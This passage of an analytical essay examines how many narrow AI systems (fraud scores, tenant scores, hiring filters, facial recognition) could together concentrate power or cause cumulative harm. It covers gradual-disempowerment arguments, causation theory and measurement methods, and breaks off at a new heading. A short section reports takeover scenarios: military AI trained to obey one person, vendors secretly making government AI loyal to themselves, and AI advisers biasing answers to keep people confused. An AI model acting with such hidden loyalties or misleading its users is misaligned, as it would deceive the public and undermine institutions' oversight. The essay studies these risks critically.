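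In 2025, the US government tried to deport foreign students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. An immigration official testified that analysts had reviewed a list of more than 5,000 people and written reports on up to about 200 of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. In September, a federal judge ruled that officials had violated the right to free speech by targeting people for their political views.

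The testimony described people doing this work, so selective enforcement doesn't depend on AI, but software could make it much cheaper. Axios had reported in March that the State Department planned to use AI to search the social media accounts of student visa holders.

### Watching crowds

The strongest evidence that a narrow tool can strengthen political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. It drew on 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

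Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

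It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. They found that weather favorable to protest increased unrest less in places where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how modern or wealthy those places were.

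The companies benefited too. Two years after a firm won its first police contract that followed unrest, it had produced about 49% more software products, including some for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a loop in which the technology strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve the technology.

The study does not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. The Communist Party already had a monopoly on power, so facial recognition helped it keep that power rather than transferring it to anyone new. The study also counts only recorded unrest, and people may have become more discontented without showing it.

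The same tool may be less effective in a country with competitive elections, because a government that can identify everyone in a large crowd may still be unwilling to punish that many voters. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees faced fines of up to about €500. Organisers estimated that as many as 200,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not take action against attendees.

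### Influencing voters and lawmakers

The feed experiments on X suggest that a platform's owner could shift some people's political opinions, but they don't show that any owner has deliberately done so to win an election. Lobbying is easier to document. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, estimated in 2025 that technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, up from €113 million in 2023.

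The biggest spenders were companies such as Meta, whose wealth comes from large platforms. Vendors of narrower tools also fight regulation that threatens their businesses. In 2025, RealPage sued the city of Berkeley and the state of New York over laws against rent-setting software, arguing that the laws violated its right to free speech.

Political spending does not always succeed. Large technology companies supported a plan to stop US states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it in July 2025. Spending figures therefore show how hard companies are trying to influence the law, but not how often they succeed.

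Companies could also put pressure on a government by refusing to supply it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that a few AI companies might become able to cut off a whole country, with an effect like a national strike. But Carvalho is describing a future where AI can do most intellectual work and much of the economy depends on it. A government that lost access to one fraud filter could buy another or go back to using staff.

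### Needing fewer people to carry out orders

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Suppose an unlawful order requires the help of 100 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If software reduces the number of officials to five, that chance falls to about 10%.

There are small signs of such a change. Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and had a larger share of their police in skilled desk jobs. In Michigan, MiDAS made tens of thousands of fraud findings with no official who could have objected to them. But the Chinese police still needed officers to make arrests, and Michigan's agency still needed staff to defend its decisions on appeal.

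### Could small harms add up to a collapse?

Some researchers think that many limited harms could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing on this subject imagines a sudden event, such as an extremely capable AI system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" alternative:

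1. Different AI systems cause local damage. For example, one spreads false news while another makes home devices easier to hack.
2. The damage spreads through particular links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. The problems make one another worse. Citizens might resist surveillance, for instance, and governments might respond with more of it.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new problem is more likely to add to the instability.
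5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse, and there is no recovery.

Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. Kasirzadeh also imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. In this scenario, AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who have learned to distrust everything they read cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

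Problems could plausibly spread and reinforce one another, as they do when an unemployed person's poor credit makes it harder to find work. It is harder to show that a whole society would lose its ability to recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected. She cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. But most of those economies recovered, so although the pandemic shows that shocks can spread quickly, it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

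This scenario also differs from claim (b). Wealth becomes extremely concentrated before the collapse, but the catastrophe is that governments and companies lose control along with everyone else.

### Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if nothing breaks down.

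They start from the premise that these institutions serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need customers with wages, and a state that relies on taxing those wages has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

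Suppose AI can do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Wages fall, so people have less to spend and pay less tax. If the state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it has less reason to listen to anyone else. Those companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow further.

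This could happen without anyone planning or wanting it. People might remain comfortable, through welfare payments or shares in AI companies, while most economic decisions stop depending on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had outbid them.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a political mechanism in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to take those decisions back, although they can still vote.

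*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that people's loss of influence would be permanent only if they also lost any realistic way of regaining it. Nothing that happened in Michigan or the Netherlands came close to that, because officials in both places were able to stop using the systems.

Oil-rich states provide a rough test of the premise. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, estimates in an interview with 80,000 Hours that oil provides about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. Perhaps governments that don't depend on taxpayers have less reason to listen to them. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, so the share of revenue may not explain the difference.

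Governments also serve people whose work they don't need. Pensioners, for example, can vote and often benefit a lot from public spending. Hadshar accepts that values and ideology affect who gets a say, but points out that most of the world's people do not live in democracies, and that values can change. Dependence on citizens probably does give governments one reason to serve them, but it is less clear how much would change if that reason disappeared and the others remained.

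Narrow tools do not remove the need for people's work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that earlier machines automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people with other work to do. Their argument depends on AI that can replace people in nearly all kinds of thinking. A hiring filter is much more like the earlier machines, and it is useful only to employers who still want to hire people.

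### Very capable AI in a few hands

Hadshar thinks extreme concentration would come mainly from much more capable AI. If AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. She worries about AI that can do most or all human work and is controlled by only a few people.

Those people could then do things that now require the cooperation of many others. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. Workers can strike or leave if they object to what their employer does. A company that could replace them with copies of an AI system would need only enough money and computers.

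The article describes three ways in which a small group could use such a workforce to gain political power:

- **Seizing an institution.** A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey one person instead of the law. A company's executives could secretly make the systems they sell to a government loyal to themselves.
- **Becoming rich enough to ignore institutions.** One company or country could grow until it produced most of the world's wealth.
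- **Keeping others confused.** AI advisers could give answers that favour the companies that built them, so that people would not see what was happening in time to resist.

Elections might continue while power becomes concentrated. Hadshar imagines an America in which political parties use biased AI systems to help choose their candidates, who then compete to offer voters the best welfare payments. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

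This is much closer to claim (b) than Kulveit and colleagues' argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is, because identifiable people end up in control. In their argument, the owners of AI companies might lose their influence too, as competition forces them to hand over more decisions to AI.

The table compares the steps in these arguments with what narrow tools can do.

| Step | Could narrow tools do it? |
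|---|---|
| Officials combine records to decide whom to pursue | Yes |
| Police use surveillance to reduce protest | Yes, at least in China |
| Distrust leaves a society unable to respond to a crisis | They could contribute, but no study shows this |
| Automation eliminates 40% of jobs | No, this needs AI that can do many kinds of work |
| States stop depending on taxes from workers | No, this needs AI that replaces most human labour |
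| A few people run a government or army without human staff | No, this needs AI that can replace nearly all officials and soldiers |

Evidence about tenant scores and fraud checks does little to support scenarios of extreme concentration, but the limits of narrow tools are no reason to dismiss them, because general AI systems are improving quickly. Narrow tools could still make extreme concentration easier, for instance if a government had already joined its databases by the time it got access to much more capable AI.

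### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. In their accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, and societies slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. But people threatened by new technology have often fought back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI.

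Jedlička also expects countries to go in different directions rather than all slide the same way, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies. Fear of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". If enough people believed a prediction that they would lose control and acted on it, they might prevent it from coming true.

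Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and cultures that might have restrained them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* develops this reply. People worried about the economy expect the state to correct it, and people worried about the state expect culture to correct that. Each expectation is reasonable on its own, but all these institutions would be weakening at once because none of them would need people as much. The reply is a good one if AI can replace most human work, but it does not apply to a rent-setting tool, which a city council can ban without relying on the software.

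The historical examples are also less comforting than they seem. The Luddites did not stop the machines, and Jedlička acknowledges that failed revolts can strengthen those in power. In China, facial recognition seems to have weakened the kind of resistance this criticism relies on. Jedlička also accepts that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and universal, but not to assume that resistance would succeed.

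A related objection is that slow harms are easier to correct than sudden ones. A military coup may succeed in a day, while courts, voters and competitors have years to respond to a harmful scoring system. Past cases partly support this. Michigan ended its automatic fraud findings within about two years, and an American judge halted the sharing of tax records seven months after the agencies agreed to it. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal, but only about eight years after the scoring began.

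But time helps only if someone notices the harm and can prove its cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* explains why slow harms are harder to see. There may be no single event to attract attention, there are usually other causes too, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. A claimant in Michigan who received a repayment demand could show it to a judge, but Ruth has no similar document to prove that she lost clients because her website was on the second page. Courts will therefore probably correct some slow harms, such as false accusations, much better than others.

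The institutions that are supposed to correct these harms may also be weak already. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that this weakness will help dependence on AI take hold, and may also result from it. Jedlička notes that societies have often escaped earlier technological traps, but that this does not guarantee they will escape the next one.

### How worried are the experts?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues ranked power centralisation fourth out of 24 AI risks by expected severity, with a score of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. The experts named only weapons and cyberattacks more often than power centralisation among their three greatest concerns.

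The experts estimated, on average, that power centralisation had an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken. It was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% with such precautions. One expert said it was perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

These estimates are rough. Only experts who considered themselves knowledgeable about a risk rated its severity, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure runs from about 12% to 25%. "Catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes, including the worldwide collapse of democracy, more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of over $100 billion. An expert could therefore have given a high estimate without expecting anything like the futures that Kasirzadeh, Kulveit or Hadshar describe.

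## If no single system is decisive, does any one of them matter?

Each vendor may say, sometimes correctly, that its own product made no difference to the combined effect of many systems, whether that effect is a catastrophe or the loss of one bank account.

Suppose a bank uses five fraud-screening systems and refuses to open an account for anyone flagged by at least three. All five flag Ruth by mistake, so the bank turns her down. Courts usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If any one system had not flagged Ruth, the other four still would have, and the bank would have refused her anyway. By this test, none of the five caused the refusal, even though she would have an account if none of them had flagged her.

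Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined, because it had more causes than it needed. The extra causes can make every cause look harmless. Three small deductions pushed Ruth's tenant score just below the letting agent's limit, so each was decisive. Two more deductions of the same size would have left her no worse off, but none of the five would have been decisive.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

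In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) defends a broader test called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. Any three of Ruth's five flags were enough for a refusal and any two were not, so each flag was necessary to every set of three that included it, and all five are causes.

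Wright relies on an American case from 1904 in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. Each discharge was trivial, but the combined stench made a neighbour's land useless. The court held: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Argenta Syndicate Management Ltd v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Some businesses were insured against losses from nearby outbreaks of disease. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed COVID-19 restrictions anyway because of cases elsewhere. The court treated each case of the disease as an equally effective cause of the restrictions.

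Timing matters under Wright's test. If one fire destroys a house before a second fire arrives, the second is not a cause. Likewise, if the bank refused Ruth as soon as it had three flags, the two that came later did not contribute.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, argue that the test can exclude the late fire only if "sufficient" already means "sufficient to cause", which would make the test circular. The test also counts even a minimal contribution as a cause, so it does not distinguish large contributions from small ones. Wright accepts this because he treats legal responsibility as a separate question.

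### One fifth each

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, measure contributions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost. If Ruth's five flags are added one at a time, the third always causes the bank to refuse her, so the system that raised it gets all the blame for that order. A system's Shapley value is its average blame over all possible orders. Each system comes third equally often, so each gets one fifth of the blame.

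In symbols, the Shapley value of contributor i is:

φ_i = Σ_{S ∋ i} [(n − s)! (s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S \ {i})]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is any set of them that includes i, and s is the number in that set. v(S) is the harm the set would cause by itself, and v(S \ {i}) is the harm it would cause without i. For Ruth, the difference between the two is 1 if the set has exactly three flags and 0 otherwise. Each system belongs to six sets of three, each with a weight of 1/30, which add up to 6/30, or one fifth.

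Shares need not be equal. In one of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where 75 units are enough to kill the fish. One firm pours 50 units and the other two pour 30 each. Under the but-for test, only the first firm is responsible, because the fish would have survived without its chemicals. But its 50 units alone could not have killed them. Its Shapley value is two thirds, and each of the others gets one sixth.

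However, a vendor's share of the blame is different from its effect. Ruth would still be refused a bank account if one or two vendors withdrew their flags, but she would get one if a third did. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, counts it as a mistake to judge an act by its share of the total instead of the difference it makes. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), gives the example of two people who together save two lives when neither could have saved anyone alone. If each would have acted whatever the other did, each made a difference of two lives.

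A court can therefore use Shapley values to help divide a bill, but they do not predict what a reform would achieve. A regulator who corrected two of the five systems would see no benefit for people like Ruth, and might give up just before correcting the third.

### Three systems from one vendor

Now suppose one vendor supplies three of the five systems. No single system is decisive, but without that vendor Ruth would have only two flags and would get her account. The vendor therefore meets the but-for test even though none of its products does. Its three flags would also have been enough to deny her the account without the other two.

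The table gives Shapley values for vendors instead of systems, assuming that each remaining system has a separate vendor.

| Systems from the largest vendor | Would Ruth get an account without that vendor? | That vendor's Shapley value | Each other vendor's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 0 |

A vendor with three systems has a Shapley value of 1 if we treat each vendor as a player, but its systems have a combined value of only 3/5 if we treat each system as a player. Lawyers have not settled whether the two smaller vendors count as causes. Wright would say they do, because a flag from either one and two flags from the large vendor make up the required three. According to Ferey and Dehez, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, leaves cases like this to the courts.

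Whether anything was decisive therefore depends on what we examine. If all five systems relied on one false entry in Ruth's credit file, that entry was decisive. The bank's three-flag rule was also decisive, because the bank could have asked an employee to check before refusing her.

An investigator could abuse this point by adding systems to the group until it became decisive. Even with five separate vendors, any three are decisive together. But those three would have to agree to change the result, whereas a vendor with three systems can change it alone. For claim (b), that power moves to particular actors, it is therefore useful to group systems by who controls them. An audit of one product at a time would miss the vendor's power over Ruth. But the vendor would not be decisive if the bank would otherwise have bought similar systems that made the same mistakes.

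### Can an act be wrong if it makes no difference?

A vendor of only one of the five systems might admit its mistake but deny that it harmed Ruth. Parfit considered a similar excuse in 1984. In his example, two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither man made the victim worse off, given what the other did. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

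Parfit later withdrew part of this argument. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he argues that, judged by all the facts, the two men acted wrongly together but neither did individually. Blame, however, depends on what each man had reason to believe. A gunman who does not know about the other is still trying to commit murder. Similarly, a vendor that ignores evidence of false flags has reason to expect that some of them will cause people to lose an account, even if Ruth's did not.

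The vendor may know that the other four systems will flag Ruth too. Parfit's reasoning suggests that it should still correct its mistake if there is any chance that enough others will do the same, because the correction might help and could do no harm. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), another blog post, argues that if the others are certain not to change, acting alone is pointless and the fault lies with them. *Overdetermination and Obligation* instead bases right and wrong in such cases on people's intentions. That might excuse vendors too easily, since they can be careless without intending to shut anyone out.

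In practice, a vendor rarely knows what the other systems will do. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) uses this kind of uncertainty to defend consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken ordered. Kagan calls examples like this triggering cases.

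Ruth's bank fits this pattern. Suppose each of the other four systems independently flags 10% of honest applicants. A false flag from the fifth is decisive if exactly two of those four have also flagged the person, which happens about 4.9% of the time (6 × 0.1² × 0.9²). If a vendor wrongly flags 1,000 people, it can therefore expect its flags to keep about 49 of them from getting an account, although it cannot tell which ones.

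Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the expected effect of one act can be much smaller than the average effect. If the butcher throws away unsold chickens, one fewer customer may just mean that he throws away one more. The problem is even clearer at the bank. If all five systems always agree because they use the same data, the other four never split evenly on whether to flag someone, so no system is ever decisive.

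### Harms without a clear threshold

Other contributions seem too small for anyone to notice. In one of Parfit's examples, wounded men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply them all. One pint gives each man only an extra drop. But across 1,000 men the drops add up to a pint, so Parfit thinks each donor does some good.

Kagan argues that this is a triggering case too. Suppose a thousand tiny steps take someone from comfort to agony, and we ask her after each step how she feels. Her answer must change somewhere, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference, and any contributor might be responsible for that step. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replies that the person's answer could change at a step where she feels no different. "Pain" may be vague in the way that "heap" is, since no single grain of sand turns a few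 grains into a heap.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist side. On this view, either many contributions each do a little harm or a few trigger a lot, and the expected harm is about the same in both cases.

Hiring filters and fraud checks usually end in a yes or a no, so Kagan's reasoning suits them well. Loss of privacy is closer to Nefsky's cases. Hundreds of cameras and sensors might together end the privacy of a city's residents without any one device doing so.

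### How large is the total, and who is responsible for how much?

Nefsky and Kagan disagree about how one contribution relates to the total harm, but both accept that the total can be large. An investigator can estimate that total without deciding how to divide it among the contributions.

Suppose 100,000 honest people apply to Ruth's bank, and each of the five systems wrongly flags 10% of them.

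| | People refused an account | Accepted if the bank drops one system | Accepted if it drops all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems' errors are independent | 856 | 486 | 856 |
| The systems always agree | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

When the systems always agree, they do almost 12 times as much total harm as when they flag people independently, yet dropping any one of them helps nobody. If a regulator tested each system separately and added up the results, it would count 2,430 refusals (5 × 486) when the systems are independent and none when they always agree. The 2,430 is too high because it counts each person with exactly three flags three times. To find the total, the regulator has to compare refusals with all five systems in use to refusals with none.

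That comparison doesn't depend on who was at fault. The answer would be the same if the vendors agreed to split compensation equally, or if one went bankrupt and paid nothing.

How compensation is divided still matters to whoever has to pay it. American law suggests dividing it by causation first and then by responsibility, so a vendor that had ignored warnings could owe more than its causal share. Ferey and Dehez show in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) that a weighted form of the Shapley value can represent both steps.

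The test courts use can also affect how careful vendors are. If courts applied only the but-for test, a vendor that expected the other four to flag the same people would have little reason to pay for better data. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that the NESS test and the Shapley value both give the right incentives to people who act at the same time, and offers some reasons to prefer the Shapley value.

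### Small decisions and many hands

Somebody chose the three-flag rule at Ruth's bank, but often nobody chooses the overall result. The economist Alfred Kahn called one version of this problem "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article, quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). If 100 consumers each choose the same option, the market may produce a large change that they would have rejected in a vote. For example, travellers choose between a car and a bus for each trip, but they never get to choose between a city built for cars and one with good public transport. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* concludes that only governments can put the larger choice to voters, though they often fail to do so.

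Employers who buy hiring filters are in a similar position. Each can choose the most accurate filter for its own vacancies, but no employer decides how many different filters the whole labour market uses. Ruth has even less say than Kahn's consumers, because she doesn't make the small decisions either.

It can also be hard to find anyone responsible inside a single organisation. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways. Thompson argues that we should ask what each official did, what choice they had, and whether their excuses are valid, rather than adopt the usual solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or everyone collectively.

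In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software, which is also made by many people. She warned of three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different parts of it. "Many hands" can describe either. Michigan's automated fraud findings look like fragmented responsibility, because an investigator could ask separately what the agency, its vendor and state lawmakers had each contributed. The case of the forty landlords who bought tenant scores that counted old rent disputes is closer to a void, at least if none of them knew what the others were doing.

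Young (2006) argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that people whose actions contribute to an unjust social process share a responsibility to help change it, even if they did nothing wrong. The idea grew out of campaigns against sweatshops, according to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016). A shopper who buys a cheap shirt may be blameless but can still press the company to improve its factories. Young expects more from those with more power to change the process. By this reasoning, the largest landlords in Ruth's city could ask their vendors to stop counting old disputes, and a landlord could not refuse to help just because its own score was not decisive.

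Critics worry that this model lets guilty people off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it plays down Americans' collective guilt for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. A vendor that knew its flags were wrong might similarly prefer to share a duty to do better with many other companies. But Young meant this kind of responsibility to supplement legal liability, so a court could still hold that vendor liable for flags it knew were wrong.

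## How could the combined effect be measured?

A bank could measure the combined harm of its five fraud checks by running the same applications with all five and then with none. An investigator can't run this test on a whole city, so measuring how several systems together affect people's jobs, homes and income requires estimating what would have happened without those systems. Environmental agencies have a similar problem when they assess combined effects on lakes and wildlife. According to IAIA's *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, countries such as the United States and Canada have assessed cumulative effects for more than 40 years.

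### One city, three systems

Environmental assessments start with the thing affected, such as a lake, which assessors call a "valued component". They call anything that puts pressure on it, such as a mine, a "stressor", as Christofi explains. IFC's *Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013), a World Bank Group handbook for private companies, divides the work into six steps, while the National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment*, a 2025 report by American scientific advisers, uses five.

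Imagine a city where employers use a shared hiring platform, the benefits office uses a fraud score and landlords use a tenant score. An assessment might go like this:

1. The city decides to protect secure housing for its 20,000 low-income renters. "Secure housing" is too vague to count, so the city also picks an indicator, the number of these renters who lose their home each year.
2. It sets boundaries. The study includes the suburbs where renters also look for flats, and covers ten years. A much larger area or longer period would make it harder to tell what caused a change.
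3. It lists the stressors, which include the three systems, rising rents and the closure of a factory. Following the National Academies' advice, it separately lists resources that help people cope, such as a hardship fund.
4. It establishes a baseline. Before the three systems arrived, 600 of the renters (3%) lost their home each year.
5. It sets a threshold. The city has emergency accommodation for 800 people a year, so it treats 800 as the limit.
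6. It estimates the effect of the systems, separately and together.

| Systems in use | Renters who lose their home each year |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Hiring platform only | 650 |
| Fraud score only | 680 |
| Tenant score only | 650 |
| All three | 900 |

The separate effects of 50, 80 and 50 add up to 180, which would bring the city to 780, just under its limit. But the three systems together add 300. A renter whose benefits stop may fall behind on the rent and have to leave. She could normally find another flat, but her arrears lower her tenant score and the hiring platform keeps her from earning a deposit. Each system could therefore pass its own assessment while the city as a whole went over the limit.

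### Why practitioners find this hard

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the city starts counting only after all three systems are in place, its baseline is 900, and a fourth system that adds 20 looks harmless. Environmental assessors often make a similar mistake. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects*, a 2025 review, notes that assessors tend to use the present day as the baseline and to stop at the edge of a jurisdiction.

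Many official assessments also lack detail. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) examined assessments in Alaska and Colorado by the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. The assessments often considered cumulative effects but rarely included methods, scope or citations for particular sites. They consistently covered air quality in more detail than other resources, perhaps because it has standard units and monitoring stations, which don't exist for access to housing or credibility with a bank.

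The last step is difficult even for experts with good data. *Cumulative Risk Assessment*, a 2012 overview of health methods, found that data on how stressors interact were scarce. A decade later, *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* reported that the theory and data were still too poor to make quantitative predictions in most real cases.

Comparing decisions, as the US National Research Council has recommended for health risks, is easier than trying to describe the whole problem. The city could estimate how many people would keep their homes if the benefits office continued paying while it checked a flagged claim. It could do this without knowing the effect of every other system.

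In 2025, the United States cut back its federal rules on cumulative effects. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In February, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, withdrew all its regulations for applying the act, and a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed the withdrawal. In a memo, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, the council's chief of staff, Scarlett (2025), pointed out that the act does not use the term "cumulative effects". Agencies still had to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not they were called cumulative. The council's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act Guidance* (2025) replaced the memo in September.

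In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that agencies need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one they are approving (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). The case concerned a Utah railway that an agency had approved without a detailed study of upstream and downstream effects (Congressional Research Service, *Deference Squared*, 2025). In November, the Environmental Protection Agency told the National Academies to stop all work on their cumulative impact assessment project. Scarlett's memo had told agencies to put efficiency and certainty first, so at least that change reflects different priorities rather than new evidence against the method.

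### Following the same person

Researchers have four main ways to estimate numbers like those in the city's table. The most direct is to link one person's results across several systems.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues put these results in a "failure matrix", with a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker. In this small invented example, 1 means a bad result:

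| | Employer | Landlord | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Li | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary audit covers one column and finds that the employer rejects half of the people. Reading across the rows shows that Ruth fails everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* measures this by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. Here the observed share is 25% and the expected share is 6.25% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25), so the ratio is 4. The measure also works when the systems do different jobs, as they do in this city.

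The ratio can mislead when failures are rare. If three systems each fail 1% of 100,000 people and their decisions are independent, an average of 0.1 people would be failed by all three. If two people actually were, the ratio would be 20, so researchers should also report the number of people.

Toups and colleagues applied their method to commercial AI services that classify text, images and speech. Every service misclassified some of the same cases. When one service improved, it mostly did so on cases that another service already got right, so systemic failure rarely became less common. Someone who tracked only each service's accuracy would have seen the services improve without learning how often they all failed on the same case.

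As with the pymetrics data, an overlap alone is not enough to identify the cause. Ruth may fail everywhere because of one false record, or because she really owes rent and lacks the qualifications for the job.

### Varying how many people are exposed

Researchers can measure a system's effect by randomly choosing who is exposed to it. But if people compete for the same jobs, a simple experiment will give the wrong total effect.

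Suppose 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, and half of the people have a gap in their employment. Without a filter, 50% of each group get jobs. With a filter that marks down gaps, there are still 500 jobs, but 40% of those with a gap get one and 60% of the others do. The filter has lowered the rate for people with gaps by 10 percentage points. Comparing the two groups would overstate that loss as 20 points, because the difference between them also includes the 10 points their competitors gained.

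Bruno Crépon and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), a study of a French programme that helped educated young people find work. They randomly set the share of eligible job-seekers who would receive help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly chose which job-seekers would receive it. This let them compare job-seekers who received no help in areas with the programme to job-seekers in areas without it.

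After eight months, those who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of people without help in the same areas. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. An experiment that compared people only within each area would have made it look much better.

A government could test a fraud score or a hiring platform the same way, by varying the share of claims or vacancies that go through it in different areas. This would be the best way to measure claim (a), that the systems together shape access to goods. Testing three systems together would take more areas, because each combination would have to be tried in some of them. Exposing people to a score that the government already expects to harm them would be unethical, but the government could instead randomise which areas stop using one.

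### Comparing places that adopt at different times

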